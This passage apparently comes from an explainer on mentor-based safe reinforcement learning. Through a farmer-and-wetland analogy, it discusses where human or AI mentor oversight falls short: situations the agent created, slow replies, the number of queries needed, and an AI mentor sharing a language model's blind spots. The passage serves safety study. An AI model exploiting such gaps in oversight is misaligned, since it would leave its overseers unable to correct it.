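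Ebtekar and Cohen point out that a mentor only has to know a safe action, and doesn't have to recognize every dangerous one. A farmer who would never drain the marsh can be a safe mentor even if he couldn't spot the danger in a complicated plan that would dry it out. This is an advantage over systems in which a person watches the agent and vetoes bad actions.

However, the mentor may have to take over in a situation that the agent created. A farmer who manages his own land safely may not know what to do with a half-built pumping station. The theorems assume that the mentor's policy is safe even when it starts from such a situation. They also assume that the mentor answers immediately. If the farmer takes a week to reply, the agent needs something safe to do in the meantime, and if a dam is leaking, there may be no safe option.

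The agent may also need more answers than a person has time to give. At one minute per question, the 32,000 questions in the one-dimensional example would take a person more than 500 hours, and the 534,000 questions for ten dimensions would take about 8,900 hours. Liaw and Plaut note that human supervision may become impractical as the number of deployed systems grows.

Using another AI system as the mentor would solve the problem of time. But if the designers use the same language model that supplied the prior, the mentor may have the same gaps as the prior. If the model listed only crops, roads and land prices when asked what people want from the land, it could well recommend draining the wetland when the learner asks for help.
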